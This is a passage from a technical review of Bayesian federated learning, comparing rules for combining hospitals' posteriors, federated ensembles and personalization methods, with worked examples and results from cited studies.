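Suppose the model has a single weight with a flat prior. Hospital 1's posterior is N(1, 1) and hospital 2's is N(3, 0.25), perhaps because hospital 2 has four times as many films. When we multiply Gaussians, their precisions (one divided by the variance) add up. The precisions here are 1 and 4, so the product has precision 5 and variance 0.2. Its mean is the average of the two hospitals' means, weighted by precision, which is (1 × 1 + 4 × 3) / 5 = 2.6.

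| Rule | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the posteriors | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Average the means and the variances | 2 | 0.625 |
| Equal mixture of the two posteriors | 2 | 1.625 |

The product assumes that the weight has the same true value at both hospitals, and that their estimates differ only because each saw a limited sample of patients. Both sets of films are then evidence about the same value, so the product is narrower than either local posterior.

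Averaging the means and variances does not follow from any assumption about the patients. If ten hospitals all reported N(1, 1), averaging would return N(1, 1), as if nine of them had contributed no films. The averaged variance also doesn't depend on how far apart the hospitals' means are.

The mixture assumes that one of the hospitals is right but nobody knows which. Its variance is 1.625, the sum of the average variance (0.625) and the variance of the two means (1).

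The product becomes overconfident when the hospitals differ. Its variance depends only on the local variances, so it would still be 0.2 if hospital 2's mean were 30. In the example, if the hospitals shared one true value, chance alone would produce a gap of 2 or more between their means about 7% of the time, so a shared value is still possible. Suppose both hospitals collect ten times as many films and their means stay the same. The gap is then 5.7 standard deviations, too large to be chance, but the product is N(2.6, 0.02). Hospital 1's estimate is 11 standard deviations from that mean, so the combined posterior practically rules out the value that hospital 1's films support, and collecting more films only makes it more certain. A better approximation would not help, because this is already the exact posterior under the false assumption that the hospitals share one true value.

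### Units in a different order

Even if the hospitals' patients are alike, their networks may represent the same function with different weights. Two ReLU units can compute f(x) = x, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Suppose both hospitals learn this function but store the units in opposite order.

| | Unit 1: input weight, output weight | Unit 2: input weight, output weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
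| Hospital 2 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Average | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The averaged network outputs zero for every input. Multiplying the hospitals' Gaussian posteriors gives the same wrong mean with less uncertainty. If every weight has a variance of 0.01 at each hospital, the product has mean 0 and variance 0.005.

The failure comes from replacing each hospital's posterior with a Gaussian that covers only one peak. The exact rule would not fail here, because every hospital's true posterior has a peak for each order, and so does their product. Hasan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated One Round Federated Learning with Bayesian Inference in the Predictive Space*, give the many peaks of neural-network posteriors as a reason to avoid combining weights at all.

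Starting the hospitals' networks from the same weights reduces the problem. If both hospitals begin with a small positive weight on unit 1 and a small negative one on unit 2, both will probably end up with hospital 1's arrangement, because it is much closer to where they started. This is presumably why McMahan and colleagues could average two networks trained from the same starting weights but not two trained from different ones. Long local training undoes the benefit because the networks move further from their common start, and a hospital with unusual patients may end up using unit 1 to detect something that no other hospital's unit 1 detects.

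Al-Shedivat, Gillenwater and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Learning via Posterior Averaging*, measured the effect of longer local training on a task with handwritten characters. FedAvg reached 84% accuracy in 86 rounds when clients made several passes over their data per round, compared with 451 rounds when they made one. But with several passes it never held 86% within 1,500 rounds, while with one pass it reached 86% after 1,360. This test cannot separate the effect of reordered units from that of ordinary disagreement between clients, since both grow with local training.

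Another remedy is to match the units before combining them, as in an earlier Bayesian method described in *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (Mohammadi, Badiei and colleagues, 2026). In *Personalized Federated Learning via Variational Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which tested a rival method, the matching method was less accurate than FedAvg on all three datasets at all three sizes. On the largest version of CIFAR-10, it reached 44% accuracy against FedAvg's 79%. Most other methods rely on a shared starting point and frequent communication rounds.

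The experiments on these methods described below used public collections of photographs, handwriting or text, split among simulated clients. None used patient data, although several of the teams mention hospitals or medical diagnosis as a motive. Most of the experiments made the clients differ by giving them different mixes of classes, which resembles differences in disease frequency more than differences in scanners.

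### Multiplying Gaussians

Federated posterior averaging (FedPA), the method that Al-Shedivat and colleagues proposed, approximates each local posterior by a Gaussian with mean μ_k and covariance C_k. The full covariance is far too large to send. FedPA avoids sending it by using the fact that the mean of the product is the point where the hospitals' pulls balance:

Σ C_k⁻¹ (w − μ_k) = 0

For the two hospitals above, this is 1 × (w − 1) + 4 × (w − 3) = 0, so w = 2.6. FedAvg with long local training amounts to leaving out C_k, and it settles at 2. Each round of FedPA works as follows:

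1. The server sends the current weights w to the clients.
2. Each client trains on its own data. It averages the weights over each pass to get one approximate sample from its posterior.
3. It estimates μ_k and C_k from these samples. Because there are so few, it pulls C_k toward a matrix that treats all weights alike.
4. It sends back C_k⁻¹ (w − μ_k), which has only one number per weight.
5. The server averages these and moves w accordingly.

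The team trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 split among 500 clients with 100 images each. After 1,500 rounds, FedPA reached 46.3% accuracy, compared with 42.1% for FedAvg with several local passes. On the handwritten characters, FedPA reached 87.3%, compared with 88% for training on the pooled data. The team used plain FedAvg for the first 400 rounds on CIFAR-100, because the samples give little information about a local posterior until training gets close to that posterior's peak.

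FedPA's main drawback for a hospital that wants uncertainty estimates is that it returns only a single network, at the peak of the joint posterior. It uses the local covariances to find better weights for that network.

### Fitting each Gaussian in the right place

In FedPA, each client fits its Gaussian without using what the other clients have found. A Gaussian that leaves out correlations between weights may fit the local posterior well in a region that the other hospitals' films rule out. Guo, Greengard and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning as Variational Inference*, addressed this with FedEP, which applies an older technique called expectation propagation. The server keeps a joint Gaussian made up of one factor per hospital, and each round has four steps:

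1. The server sends the joint Gaussian to the hospitals.
2. Each hospital divides out its own factor. What remains summarizes the other hospitals' data.
3. The hospital trains on its own films with that summary as the prior, and fits a Gaussian to the result.
4. It sends back the ratio of the new Gaussian to the old one, and the server multiplies the ratios into the joint Gaussian, usually only part of the way for stability.

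In the example, hospital 1 divides its N(1, 1) out of the joint N(2.6, 0.2) and gets N(3, 0.25), which is hospital 2's evidence. When it combines that with its own films, it gets N(2.6, 0.2) again, so the process has converged.

Guo and colleagues tested FedEP on 200 random pairs of correlated two-dimensional Gaussians, using approximations that ignored the correlations. FedAvg's estimate of the joint mean was off by 0.54 on average, FedPA's by 0.26, and FedEP's by about one ten-millionth. On CIFAR-100, FedEP reached up to 50.7% accuracy after 1,500 rounds, compared with 48.4% for the team's own run of FedPA.

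They also measured calibration error on CIFAR-100, both for the single network at the peak and for the average of ten networks drawn from the joint Gaussian. They tried four ways of estimating the variances in FedEP.

| Method | Calibration error, single network | Calibration error, average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.195 | not applicable |
| FedPA | 0.136 | not measured |
| FedEP, same variance for every weight | 0.049 | 0.079 |
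| FedEP, variances from sampled weights | 0.059 | 0.046 |
| FedEP, Laplace approximation | 0.088 | 0.066 |
| FedEP, variational inference | 0.059 | 0.022 |

The single network already achieves most of the improvement over FedAvg. The version with the same variance for every weight was the most accurate, at 50.8%, even though it cannot represent that the data determine some weights better than others. Sampling networks from it made calibration worse. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the joint posterior is right, and a hospital that wants to average over sampled networks should probably prefer the variational version, which was 49.5% accurate when averaged.

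FedEP requires each participant to store its own factor between rounds. This is impractical for millions of phones but easy for a few hospitals that take part in every round. Guo and colleagues note that nobody has yet proved when this kind of method converges.

### Does the choice of rule matter?

With mean-field BNNs, the server can combine each weight separately. Ozer, Akgül and colleagues (2022) compared five rules for doing this in *How to Combine Variational Bayesian Networks in Federated Learning*, using small image networks whose last three layers were Bayesian. The table shows what each rule gives for the two-hospital example, then its results on CIFAR-10 with uneven class mixes. In one setting, ten clients took part in every round. In the other, the data were split among 100 clients, and ten chosen at random took part in each round.

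| Rule | Example: mean, variance | 10 clients: accuracy (%), calibration error | 100 clients: accuracy (%), calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool samples from all clients | 2, 1.625 | 58.5, 0.134 | 19.1, 0.049 |
| Average the variances | 2, 0.625 | 61.5, 0.065 | 26.9, 0.056 |
| Average the logarithms of the variances | 2, 0.5 | 67.6, 0.032 | 60.6, 0.048 |
| Average one random draw per client | 2, 0.31 | 67.3, 0.032 | 60.9, 0.042 |
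| Multiply, with a correction for client weights | 2.6, 0.2 | 67.0, 0.035 | 60.8, 0.044 |
| Ordinary networks, averaged | no variance | 65.9, 0.044 | 61.2, 0.104 |

The three rules that give narrow distributions perform almost equally, and the two that give wide ones perform very poorly with 100 clients. Pooling has a low calibration error in that setting only because its networks have low confidence in every prediction, which matches their 19% accuracy.

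One likely reason for the collapse is that a single client with little data on a feature can dominate an average of variances. Suppose nine clients report a variance of 0.001 for a weight and one reports 1, the prior's value. The average variance is about 0.1, while averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 0.002. With 100 clients, each has less data, so this should happen more often.

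With ten clients, though, the wide rules sometimes did better. On photographs of house numbers, averaging the variances gave a calibration error of 0.017, compared with about 0.062 for the narrow rules, and slightly higher accuracy. Ozer and colleagues found no rule that was consistently best with ten clients, the setting closer to a group of hospitals.

Jamoussi, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Geometric Barycenters for Bayesian Federated Learning*, place several of these rules in one framework. A barycenter is the distribution with the smallest average distance from the local posteriors, and each way of measuring distance gives a different rule. With the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, the barycenter averages the precisions:

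variance = 1 / Σ (r_k / σ_k²)

where r_k is hospital k's share of the data. In the example, with equal shares, this gives N(2.6, 0.4). With the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another, the barycenter averages the standard deviations and gives N(2, 0.56).

A barycenter averages the hospitals' posteriors but does not add up their evidence. If ten hospitals have identical posteriors, the barycenter is that same posterior, however many films they represent together. The barycenter above, N(2.6, 0.4), has the same mean as the exact product but twice the variance. With K equal hospitals, the barycenter would have K times the variance of the exact product.

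Jamoussi and colleagues tested both barycenters against three of Ozer's rules, with ten clients and three image datasets. No rule had significantly better log-likelihood than another. The number of Bayesian layers mattered more, since adding layers generally improved both calibration and log-likelihood, though it made rounds longer. The rules probably make so little difference because clients restart from a common distribution every round, which keeps their posteriors close. If hospitals communicate only once, the choice of rule should matter much more.

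### When local guarantees do not survive averaging

Mohammadi and colleagues studied the case of a single round, where the server has no chance to correct a bad average. They wanted a lower bound on the probability that a network drawn at random from the combined BNN would keep its answer for a given image if every pixel changed by up to a thousandth of its range. Each hospital can calculate such a bound for its own BNN, but the bounds do not carry over to the average. In the earlier example, two networks that both compute f(x) = x average to one that computes zero.

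In this method, each client chooses up to eight boxes in weight space and calculates how much of its posterior each contains. For each combination of one box per client, the server averages the boxes' edges, which gives exactly the box of all possible averaged networks. It checks whether every network in that box keeps its answer. Adding up the probabilities of the combinations that pass gives the guarantee.

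The tests used handwritten digits and clothing pictures, with two, three or five clients. The guaranteed probability averaged between 23% and 47%, depending on the dataset and network size. Searching for safe boxes directly under the averaged distribution raised it to between 73% and 91%. The shortfall grew with the number of clients and the differences between them. These percentages are lower bounds, so the true probabilities may be much higher.

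The experiment can't show whether averaging or multiplying is the better rule, because the team fixed the standard deviation of every weight at 0.00001, and both rules give the same mean when the variances are equal. They describe their work as a study of how averaging affects the guarantees, not a study of calibration.

### Letting hospitals differ

None of these rules lets the true weights vary from one hospital to the next. A hierarchical model does. It assumes that each hospital has its own weight w_k, drawn from a distribution that all the hospitals share:

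w_k ~ N(m, τ²)

Here τ is how much hospitals typically differ. If τ = 0, all hospitals have the same weight and the answer is the product. As τ grows, each hospital relies more on its own films alone. With τ² = 1 and a flat prior on m, the two-hospital example becomes:

| | Product | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | N(2.6, 0.2) | N(1.62, 0.69) |
| Hospital 2 | N(2.6, 0.2) | N(2.85, 0.23) |
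| A new hospital | N(2.6, 0.2) | N(2.23, 1.77) |

Hospital 1 has few films, so its estimate moves considerably toward hospital 2's, while hospital 2's hardly moves. A hospital that took no part in training gets a wide distribution, which is the right warning for its clinicians. The difficulty is estimating τ from the differences between hospitals. Two hospitals provide almost no information about it, and even ten give only a rough estimate.

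*Federated Data Analytics* (Yue, Al Kontar and Estrada Gómez, 2022) worked this out for linear regression, with aircraft engine monitoring as one application. *FedHB* (Kim and Hospedales, 2023) applies the same idea to neural networks. The clients update their own distributions while the shared one stays fixed, and then the server updates the shared one. FedAvg is a special case, as is FedProx, a variant that penalizes clients for moving far from the shared weights.

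Zhang and Li's method, pFedBayes, is a simpler relative. Each client uses the current global distribution, q_global, as the prior for its own BNN and minimizes

−E[ log p(D_k | w) ] + ζ KL( q_k ‖ q_global )

where q_k is the client's own distribution and ζ controls how closely it must stay to the global one. While it trains, the client also adjusts a copy of the global distribution toward q_k. It sends the copy to the server, which averages the copies, and keeps q_k for its own predictions.

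In the tests, each client saw only five of the ten classes. On CIFAR-10 with 25 training images per class, the personalized networks were 61.4% accurate, compared with 49.7% for the best competitor. With 450 images per class, the margin fell to about six points. The global network was 64.4% accurate in that setting, compared with 79.1% for FedAvg, so a hospital joining later would have been better off with FedAvg's network. *Federated Learning via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2023), an extended version of the work, reports a similar lead of 12.4 points on the small CIFAR-10 task after 800 rounds.

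These figures measure accuracy, and pFedBayes's uncertainty estimates may be unreliable for two reasons. The global distribution already reflects each client's own data, so using it as a prior counts those data again. FedEP avoids this by dividing out the client's own factor first. The pFedBayes experiments also set ζ to 10, which is equivalent to counting each training image as a tenth of an image. The width of the resulting distributions therefore depends partly on a setting chosen for accuracy. A hospital using pFedBayes would need to check calibration on its own films.

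Meta-BayFL, a more recent method from *Probabilistic Federated Learning on Uncertain and Heterogeneous Data with Model Personalization* (Rahman and Nguyen, 2026), personalizes the training instead of the prior. Each client sets aside a fifth of its training data and trains temporary copies of the global BNN at several learning rates. It then trains its real copy at the rate that gave the lowest loss on the held-out data. The server takes a plain average of the results. Rahman and Nguyen report up to 7.42% higher accuracy than other methods on three photograph datasets. Choosing a learning rate helps a client with noisy or scarce data train stably, but the averaging step still has the problems described above.

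### Combining predictions instead of weights

Combining the networks' predictions avoids the ordering problem. *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning in Medical Imaging with Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes FedPPD, which does this in part. Each client draws several networks from its local posterior, trains one new network, the student, to reproduce their average prediction, and sends the student to the server. This makes prediction fast and needs no Gaussian approximation. However, according to Jamoussi and colleagues, the server either averages the students' weights, which brings the ordering problem back, or trains another student from them.

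Hasan and colleagues combine the predictions themselves, and their analysis shows that this changes which rule is overconfident. Suppose five hospitals have all seen many films like the new patient's, and all correctly give an 80% probability of pneumothorax. A mixture of their predictions is 80%. Multiplying them gives

0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) = 99.9%

Multiplying the five answers treats them as independent evidence about this patient, but they all describe the same 20% of patients without a pneumothorax. The exact rule for weights avoids this problem because the hospitals' data are independent given the weights, though not given one patient's diagnosis.

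If only one hospital has seen such films, and the others predict 50% because they have no relevant data, the product is correct and the mixture is not. The 50% predictions cancel out of the product, leaving 80%, but pull the mixture down to 56%. Hasan and colleagues prove that when hospitals have similar patients, the product is overconfident and the mixture is calibrated, and that when their patients do not overlap, the product is calibrated and the mixture is underconfident.

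The proof assumes that a network returns to 50% on films unlike its training data, but ReLU networks often do not. If the network at one of the four inexperienced hospitals predicts 1% instead of 50%, the product falls from 80% to 4%, while the mixture falls only to 46%.

Their method, β-Predictive Bayes, chooses a point between the two rules:

log p_β = β log p_product + (1 − β) log p_mixture + constant

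Here p_product is the product of the hospitals' predictions divided by the prior prediction to the power K−1. The method needs one round:

1. Each client draws networks from its posterior and sends them to the server.
2. The server averages the predictions of each client's networks.
3. It chooses the β that gives the highest likelihood on a labeled dataset of its own.
4. It trains one student network to reproduce the combined predictions.

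The experiments with β-Predictive Bayes used five clients, five image datasets and five tabular datasets. On the images, it had the best log-likelihood, which stayed fairly stable as the clients' data became more different, while the other methods generally got worse. The tabular experiments also included a method that multiplies Gaussian approximations in weight space. That method had the worst log-likelihood of the seven methods on three of the five datasets and the second worst on the other two. β-Predictive Bayes with a student network had the best on four, and a simple mixture did better on the fifth, a forest fire dataset.

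Hospitals would need a labeled dataset that the server is allowed to hold. In these experiments, that dataset was a fifth of the original training data, so it matched the clients' data unusually well. A public collection of chest X-rays could be used, but the β that suits it may not suit the hospitals' own patients. The student network also returns only one probability per X-ray. To tell patient A from patient B, a hospital would have to keep and run all the sampled networks.

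## How can hospitals build a deep ensemble together?

A deep ensemble combines its members' predictions, so its members do not need matching weights. In principle, each hospital could train its own network and the group could average the answers. Linsner, Adilova and colleagues (2021), in *Approaches to Uncertainty Quantification in Federated Deep Learning*, compared this idea with three alternatives, using 20 simulated sites:

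- Local models: each site trains its own network and exchanges nothing, which gives 20 members.
- Global models: all 20 sites train four networks side by side, each with its own random starting weights and its own run of federated learning.
- Fixed groups: the sites split into four groups of five, and each group trains one network.
- Random regrouping: there are again four groups, but the sites change groups at random after every round.

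The team trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, split evenly so that each site had about 2,500 images and the same mix of classes. The table also includes federated versions of dropout and SWAG. Unfamiliar-image detection is the AUROC for telling pictures of house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, and error detection is the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones. Both are calculated from total entropy.

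| Design | Accuracy (%) | Unfamiliar-image detection | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global model | 86.6 | 0.924 | 0.888 |
| Local models | 72.7 | 0.679 | 0.788 |
| Four global models | 89.0 | 0.937 | 0.891 |
| Fixed groups | 83.4 | 0.860 | 0.858 |
| Random regrouping | 86.7 | 0.920 | 0.887 |
| Federated dropout | 86.3 | 0.913 | 0.880 |
| Federated SWAG | 87.1 | 0.924 | 0.892 |

Only the ensemble of four global models clearly beat a single global model, and it took four times as much training. The local models did badly because each was trained on only a twentieth of the photographs. Their predictions were uncertain for most images, whether correct or not, so high uncertainty no longer identified unfamiliar images. Fixed groups had the same problem less severely, since each member was trained on a quarter of the data.

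Linsner and colleagues detected unfamiliar images better with the entropy of the four global models' average prediction (0.937) than with the variance of their predictions (0.804), which measures how much the models disagree. The intensive-care study described earlier also found that total entropy was the more useful measure.

Federated dropout needs no extra communication. Every site trains with dropout, the server averages the weights as usual, and each site keeps dropout on when it makes predictions. The large gain that Linsner and colleagues report from it on CIFAR-10 came from using dropout during training, and repeating the prediction with random units off added nothing. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.742 for a global model trained without dropout, 0.913 for federated dropout, and 0.924 for a global model trained with dropout and run once with it off.

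In federated SWAG, the sites first train one global model. In the last round, each site continues training on its own data and records the mean and variance of every weight, and the server averages the means and the variances. Sending both doubles the communication in that round. The averaged variance ignores differences between the sites' means, as in the earlier two-hospital example. This probably had little effect here, because sites with the same mix of photographs end up with similar means.

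Linsner and colleagues recommend SWAG as precise and easy to use, although it improved accuracy by only half a point and did not improve detection of unfamiliar images. The German Aerospace Center offers these methods on its federated learning platform, and its guide, *Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, recommends SWAG for heterogeneous data. The guide cites Linsner's study as evidence, but that study had no heterogeneity between sites.

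### Members that differ, models that match

Hospitals cannot use one set of networks well for both weight averaging and an ensemble, because averaging requires nearly identical networks and an ensemble requires networks that make different mistakes. If hospitals start from different random weights, averaging fails because of the unit-ordering problem described earlier. Starting from the same weights makes averaging work, but the networks then give similar answers and add little to an ensemble.

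Four global models, one for each ensemble member, avoid this conflict. The hospitals train each model in a separate federation, starting every round from the same weights, and the server averages their trained weights. The four models begin from different random weights, and each hospital averages their predictions.

Kwan and Song (2023), in *FedSDD*, measured how much it matters to train an ensemble's models separately. They split CIFAR-10 among 20 clients, eight of which took part in each round, and trained small ResNet-20 networks. They compared ensembles of the networks that clients returned after starting from one global model with ensembles of four separately trained global models.

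They also tested the sampling step of Chen and Chao's *FedBE* (2020), in which the server fits a distribution to the clients' weights and draws extra networks from it. Suppose three hospitals return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for one weight. The server can draw that weight from a Gaussian with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.16. Or it can average the three values using random shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of fractions that add up to one. Shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would give a weight of 0.34. Both methods produce networks close to the ones the hospitals sent.

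| What makes the prediction | Accuracy, mildly uneven class mixes (%) | Accuracy, very uneven class mixes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One global model | 88.5 | 78.7 |
| Client networks from one global model | 88.8 | 80.2 |
| The same, with the global model and ten Dirichlet samples | 88.7 | 80.3 |
| One of four global models, alone | 86.7 | 70.7 |
| Average of four global models | 90.6 | 81.8 |
| Average of four global models, each from its last four rounds | 90.7 | 84.0 |

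With mildly uneven data, an ensemble of client networks from one global model gained 0.3 points, while an ensemble of four separate global models gained two. Only two of the eight clients trained each of the four models in each round, so each was worse alone than a single global model trained by all eight, but their average was better. With very uneven data, the client networks also helped, presumably because training on different classes makes them differ more. These results varied by about two points between runs, so the order of the ensembles is uncertain except for the last row. Adding FedBE's samples did not improve on the client networks in either case.

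*Fed-ensemble* (Shi, Lai and colleagues, 2021) uses a more orderly form of regrouping. With two models and two groups of hospitals, group 1 trains model A and group 2 trains model B in one round, and they swap in the next. After every two rounds, both models have learned from both groups, and no hospital has trained more than one model per round. With K models and K groups, the full rotation takes K rounds. Only some of the hospitals train each model in a round, as in Kwan and Song's experiment, and every hospital eventually has to store all the models.

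It is less clear why random regrouping brought Linsner and colleagues no gain over one global model. If sites carried their trained weights to their new groups, the server would average networks that came from different global models, and the four global models would gradually merge into one. Linsner and colleagues do not say whether the weights moved with the sites.

Shi and colleagues also proved that, for extremely wide networks, the models behave like independent samples from one posterior distribution. The proof assumes that weights that are optimal for all clients' combined data are also optimal for each client's own data. This assumption fails when hospitals label the same finding differently.

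### Distilling the ensemble into one network

Several groups have tried to reduce the ensemble to a single network. In FedDF, introduced in *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (2020), the server runs all the client networks on unlabeled images, averages their predictions, and trains the global model to match the average. Because the server matches predictions, the hospitals can use networks of different designs. FedBE distills its larger ensemble in the same way, and *Bayesian Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, notes that an accurate version needs as many sampled networks as possible.

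In Kwan and Song's tests, FedDF did not reliably improve on FedAvg. On CIFAR-10, it reached 80.0% accuracy against FedAvg's 78.7% with very uneven data, but 88.0% against 88.5% with mildly uneven data. On CIFAR-100 with very uneven data, it was slightly worse than FedAvg.

Distillation can also make the members more alike. Kwan and Song first trained all four of their global models to imitate the ensemble after every round. This raised the accuracy of the single model from 86.7% to 88.6% but lowered the ensemble's from 90.6% to 89.2%. When only one of the four imitated the ensemble, that model reached 89.1% and the ensemble's accuracy was 90.3%. Their server needs only the average network for each group, not any individual hospital's network, so the hospitals can encrypt their updates in a way that reveals only the total.

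Like the student network in β-Predictive Bayes, the distilled network returns only one probability per image, so a hospital that wants to measure disagreement between models would also have to keep the undistilled ones. Kwan and Song's design allows this because the other three models remain independent, but they tested only accuracy.

The server also needs images that resemble the hospitals' own. Kwan and Song used CIFAR-100 photographs for the CIFAR-10 task. *DENSE* (2021) instead uses the client networks to generate synthetic images and distills on those. With either source, the student learns the ensemble's uncertainty only on the kinds of images the server has, so it may be overconfident about a rare finding that none of them show.

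### When the hospitals' patients differ

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Health Data*, tested federated ensembles on health data divided by its actual sources. The heart disease data cover 740 patients from four hospitals in three countries, and one hospital had only 30 training patients. The skin lesion data have 23,247 images from four hospitals, divided into six clients because one hospital had used three imaging systems over the years. The activity recognition data came from eight people wearing motion sensors, each treated as a client.

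Each ensemble had five global networks, or four for the skin images. Zhang and colleagues trained them by FedAvg and, for comparison, on the pooled data. They then tried personalization. Its simplest form is fine-tuning, in which each client continues training the finished global networks on its own records. In each cell of the table, the first number is the AUROC for detecting errors. The second is a selective-prediction score, the model's performance after it refers the 40% of cases it is least certain about. Performance means accuracy for heart disease and scores that weight every class equally for the other two tasks.

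| Task | Pooled data | FedAvg | FedAvg, then local fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.618 / 0.810 | 0.580 / 0.684 | 0.697 / 0.865 |
| Skin lesions | 0.766 / 0.917 | 0.804 / 0.847 | 0.866 / 0.953 |
| Activity sensors | 0.816 / 0.923 | 0.788 / 0.877 | 0.907 / 0.991 |

The FedAvg ensemble's uncertainty was almost useless for choosing which heart disease patients to refer. Its accuracy was 66.5% on all the patients and 68.4% on those left after 40% were referred. Referral removed only about 43% of its errors, while random referral would remove about 40%. It removed about 56% of the pooled ensemble's errors and about 63% of the fine-tuned ensemble's.

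The skin lesion results only partly support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that uncertainty estimates get worse under FedAvg. The FedAvg ensemble was better than the pooled ensemble at telling its errors from its correct answers (0.804 against 0.766), but it did worse after referral (0.847 against 0.917). This is because it started out less accurate (72.5% against 79.7%), and its advantage in spotting errors did not make up for that.

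They also conclude that deep ensembles were consistently the best method. That holds after fine-tuning, where the ensemble beat both a plain network and Monte Carlo dropout on both measures in all three tasks. Under plain FedAvg it often does not hold:

- For heart disease, the ensemble's AUROC for errors was 0.580, against 0.596 for the plain network and 0.600 for dropout.
- For the activity sensors, dropout was better on both measures, at 0.817 and 0.894 against 0.788 and 0.877.
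- When the team scored all the heart patients as one group, the plain network trained on pooled data was 80.6% accurate and the ensemble 75.6%.

The heart disease test set has only 254 patients, so differences of one or two points there mean little. The reported variation between runs is also too low for the ensembles, because the repeats shared many networks. The team trained ten global networks and drew five at random for each repeat.

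### Why local fine-tuning helps

An ensemble cannot correct a mistake that all its members learn from the same mixture of hospitals. In the earlier example of disease prevalence, a positive film meant a 50% probability of pneumothorax at the trauma center and 8% at the outpatient clinic. If each contributes 10,000 films, 990 of the 2,880 positive films show a pneumothorax, so the shared model learns a probability of 34%, which is wrong at both sites if nothing else on the film reveals the hospital. Five shared models would all give about 34%. Fine-tuning on the clinic's own films moves the probability toward 8%.

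This also explains how a fine-tuned federated model can beat one trained on pooled data, since the pooled model learns the same 34%. Zhang and colleagues did not fine-tune their pooled models, so their results show the value of local adaptation but not that exchanging weights is better than sharing records. Hospitals that could pool their data could also fine-tune afterwards.

They compared fine-tuning with two methods that personalize the networks during training. FedBN averages everything except the batch normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network and stay at each hospital. This can correct for a scanner that produces brighter images. FedAP does the same but also gives more weight to hospitals with similar data when averaging. It did at least as well as FedBN in nearly every comparison. On the activity sensors, FedBN barely improved on FedAvg, probably because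 the eight people differed more in what they did than in how the sensors recorded it.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning at a hospital with 30 patients could also overfit the model to them, making it more accurate but its uncertainty estimates worse. They did not see this on average, but they tested each model only on patients from its own hospital.

### One network with several exits

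To reduce computation, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2024), from the same Cambridge group, attached small classifiers called early exits to the middle layers of a network in *FedEE*. Each exit averages the features at its layer and passes them through two small layers to make its own prediction. A single pass through the network produces all these predictions, and their average is the ensemble's answer. The hospitals share and average the main network using FedAvg, but each keeps its own exits and trains them only on its own patients.

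For the skin images, the exits increased the number of weights in the network from 4.0 to 4.7 million, compared with 20.1 million for five separate networks. The group replaced the heart disease data with 13,015 short heart sound recordings from six databases. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors.

| Task | Ensemble, FedAvg | FedEE, FedAvg | Ensemble, fine-tuned | FedEE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
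| Activity sensors | 0.788 | 0.856 | 0.907 | 0.896 |
| Skin lesions | 0.804 | 0.822 | 0.866 | 0.875 |
| Heart sounds | 0.871 | 0.885 | 0.903 | 0.917 |

FedEE and the ensemble perform about equally once both have been fine-tuned. This is a good result for FedEE, which needs a fifth of the training and communication. FedEE looks clearly better in the FedAvg columns, but that comparison favors it because its exits are personalized and the ensemble's networks are not.

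In an additional test on the activity data, the hospitals shared the exits as well. The AUROC for detecting errors was then 0.782, close to the plain network's 0.769 and well below the 0.856 with local exits. Most of FedEE's advantage over a plain network on this task therefore came from personalization, and little from averaging several exits. A hospital with a limited budget should probably fine-tune one shared network before training five.

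In the heart sound experiment, one database supplied more than two-thirds of the training recordings, and the plain FedAvg network served that site much better than the others. Its accuracy was 85.6% when sites were weighted by size, but only 67.1% when every site counted equally. An ensemble of five FedAvg networks also had an equal-weight accuracy of 67.1%. Fine-tuning raised this to 81.8% for the plain network and 83.8% for the ensemble, while FedEE reached 78.6% without fine-tuning.

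FedEE's uncertainty was lowest for a client's own data, higher for other clients' data and highest for a separate activity dataset. It distinguished that dataset from familiar data with an AUROC of 0.825. If the same pattern holds for patients, a personalized model would refer more patients to clinicians when they resemble another hospital's patients. That is useful if the personalized model has become worse at such patients, but it would also send clinicians some cases that the shared model could have handled.

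Zhang and colleagues calculate that FedEE would need to refer less than 30% of cases to reach 90% accuracy on each of the three tasks, and less than 40% to reach 95%. They assume that clinicians get every referred case right, but the treatment experiment with withheld scores gives good reason to doubt this.

### Tests on real hospital networks

The Cambridge studies divided the data by actual hospital, but the group ran all the training on one GPU in its own laboratory. Many other studies split a single dataset at random. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification*, a 2026 study that did this, warns that its results are not evidence of performance across hospitals, because artificial splits cannot reproduce differences between scanners, patients and the people who label the images.

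Recent work on larger groups of hospitals mostly uses random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Hospitals can easily combine their forests by pooling the trees, without aligning any weights. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. It combined the hospitals' random forests as an ensemble and averaged the weights of logistic regressions and small neural networks. Compared with training alone, AUC rose by an average of 0.053 for the forests, 0.060 for the neural networks and 0.002 for logistic regression. Only hospitals with fewer than 500 patients gained substantially. *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms* (Veeranki, Hayn and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach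 to predicting delirium from the records of 11 Austrian hospitals.

The loss for logistic regression has a single valley, as described earlier, so random starts alone cannot produce a useful ensemble. For such models, the German Aerospace Center's guide suggests training ensemble members on different subsets of the data.

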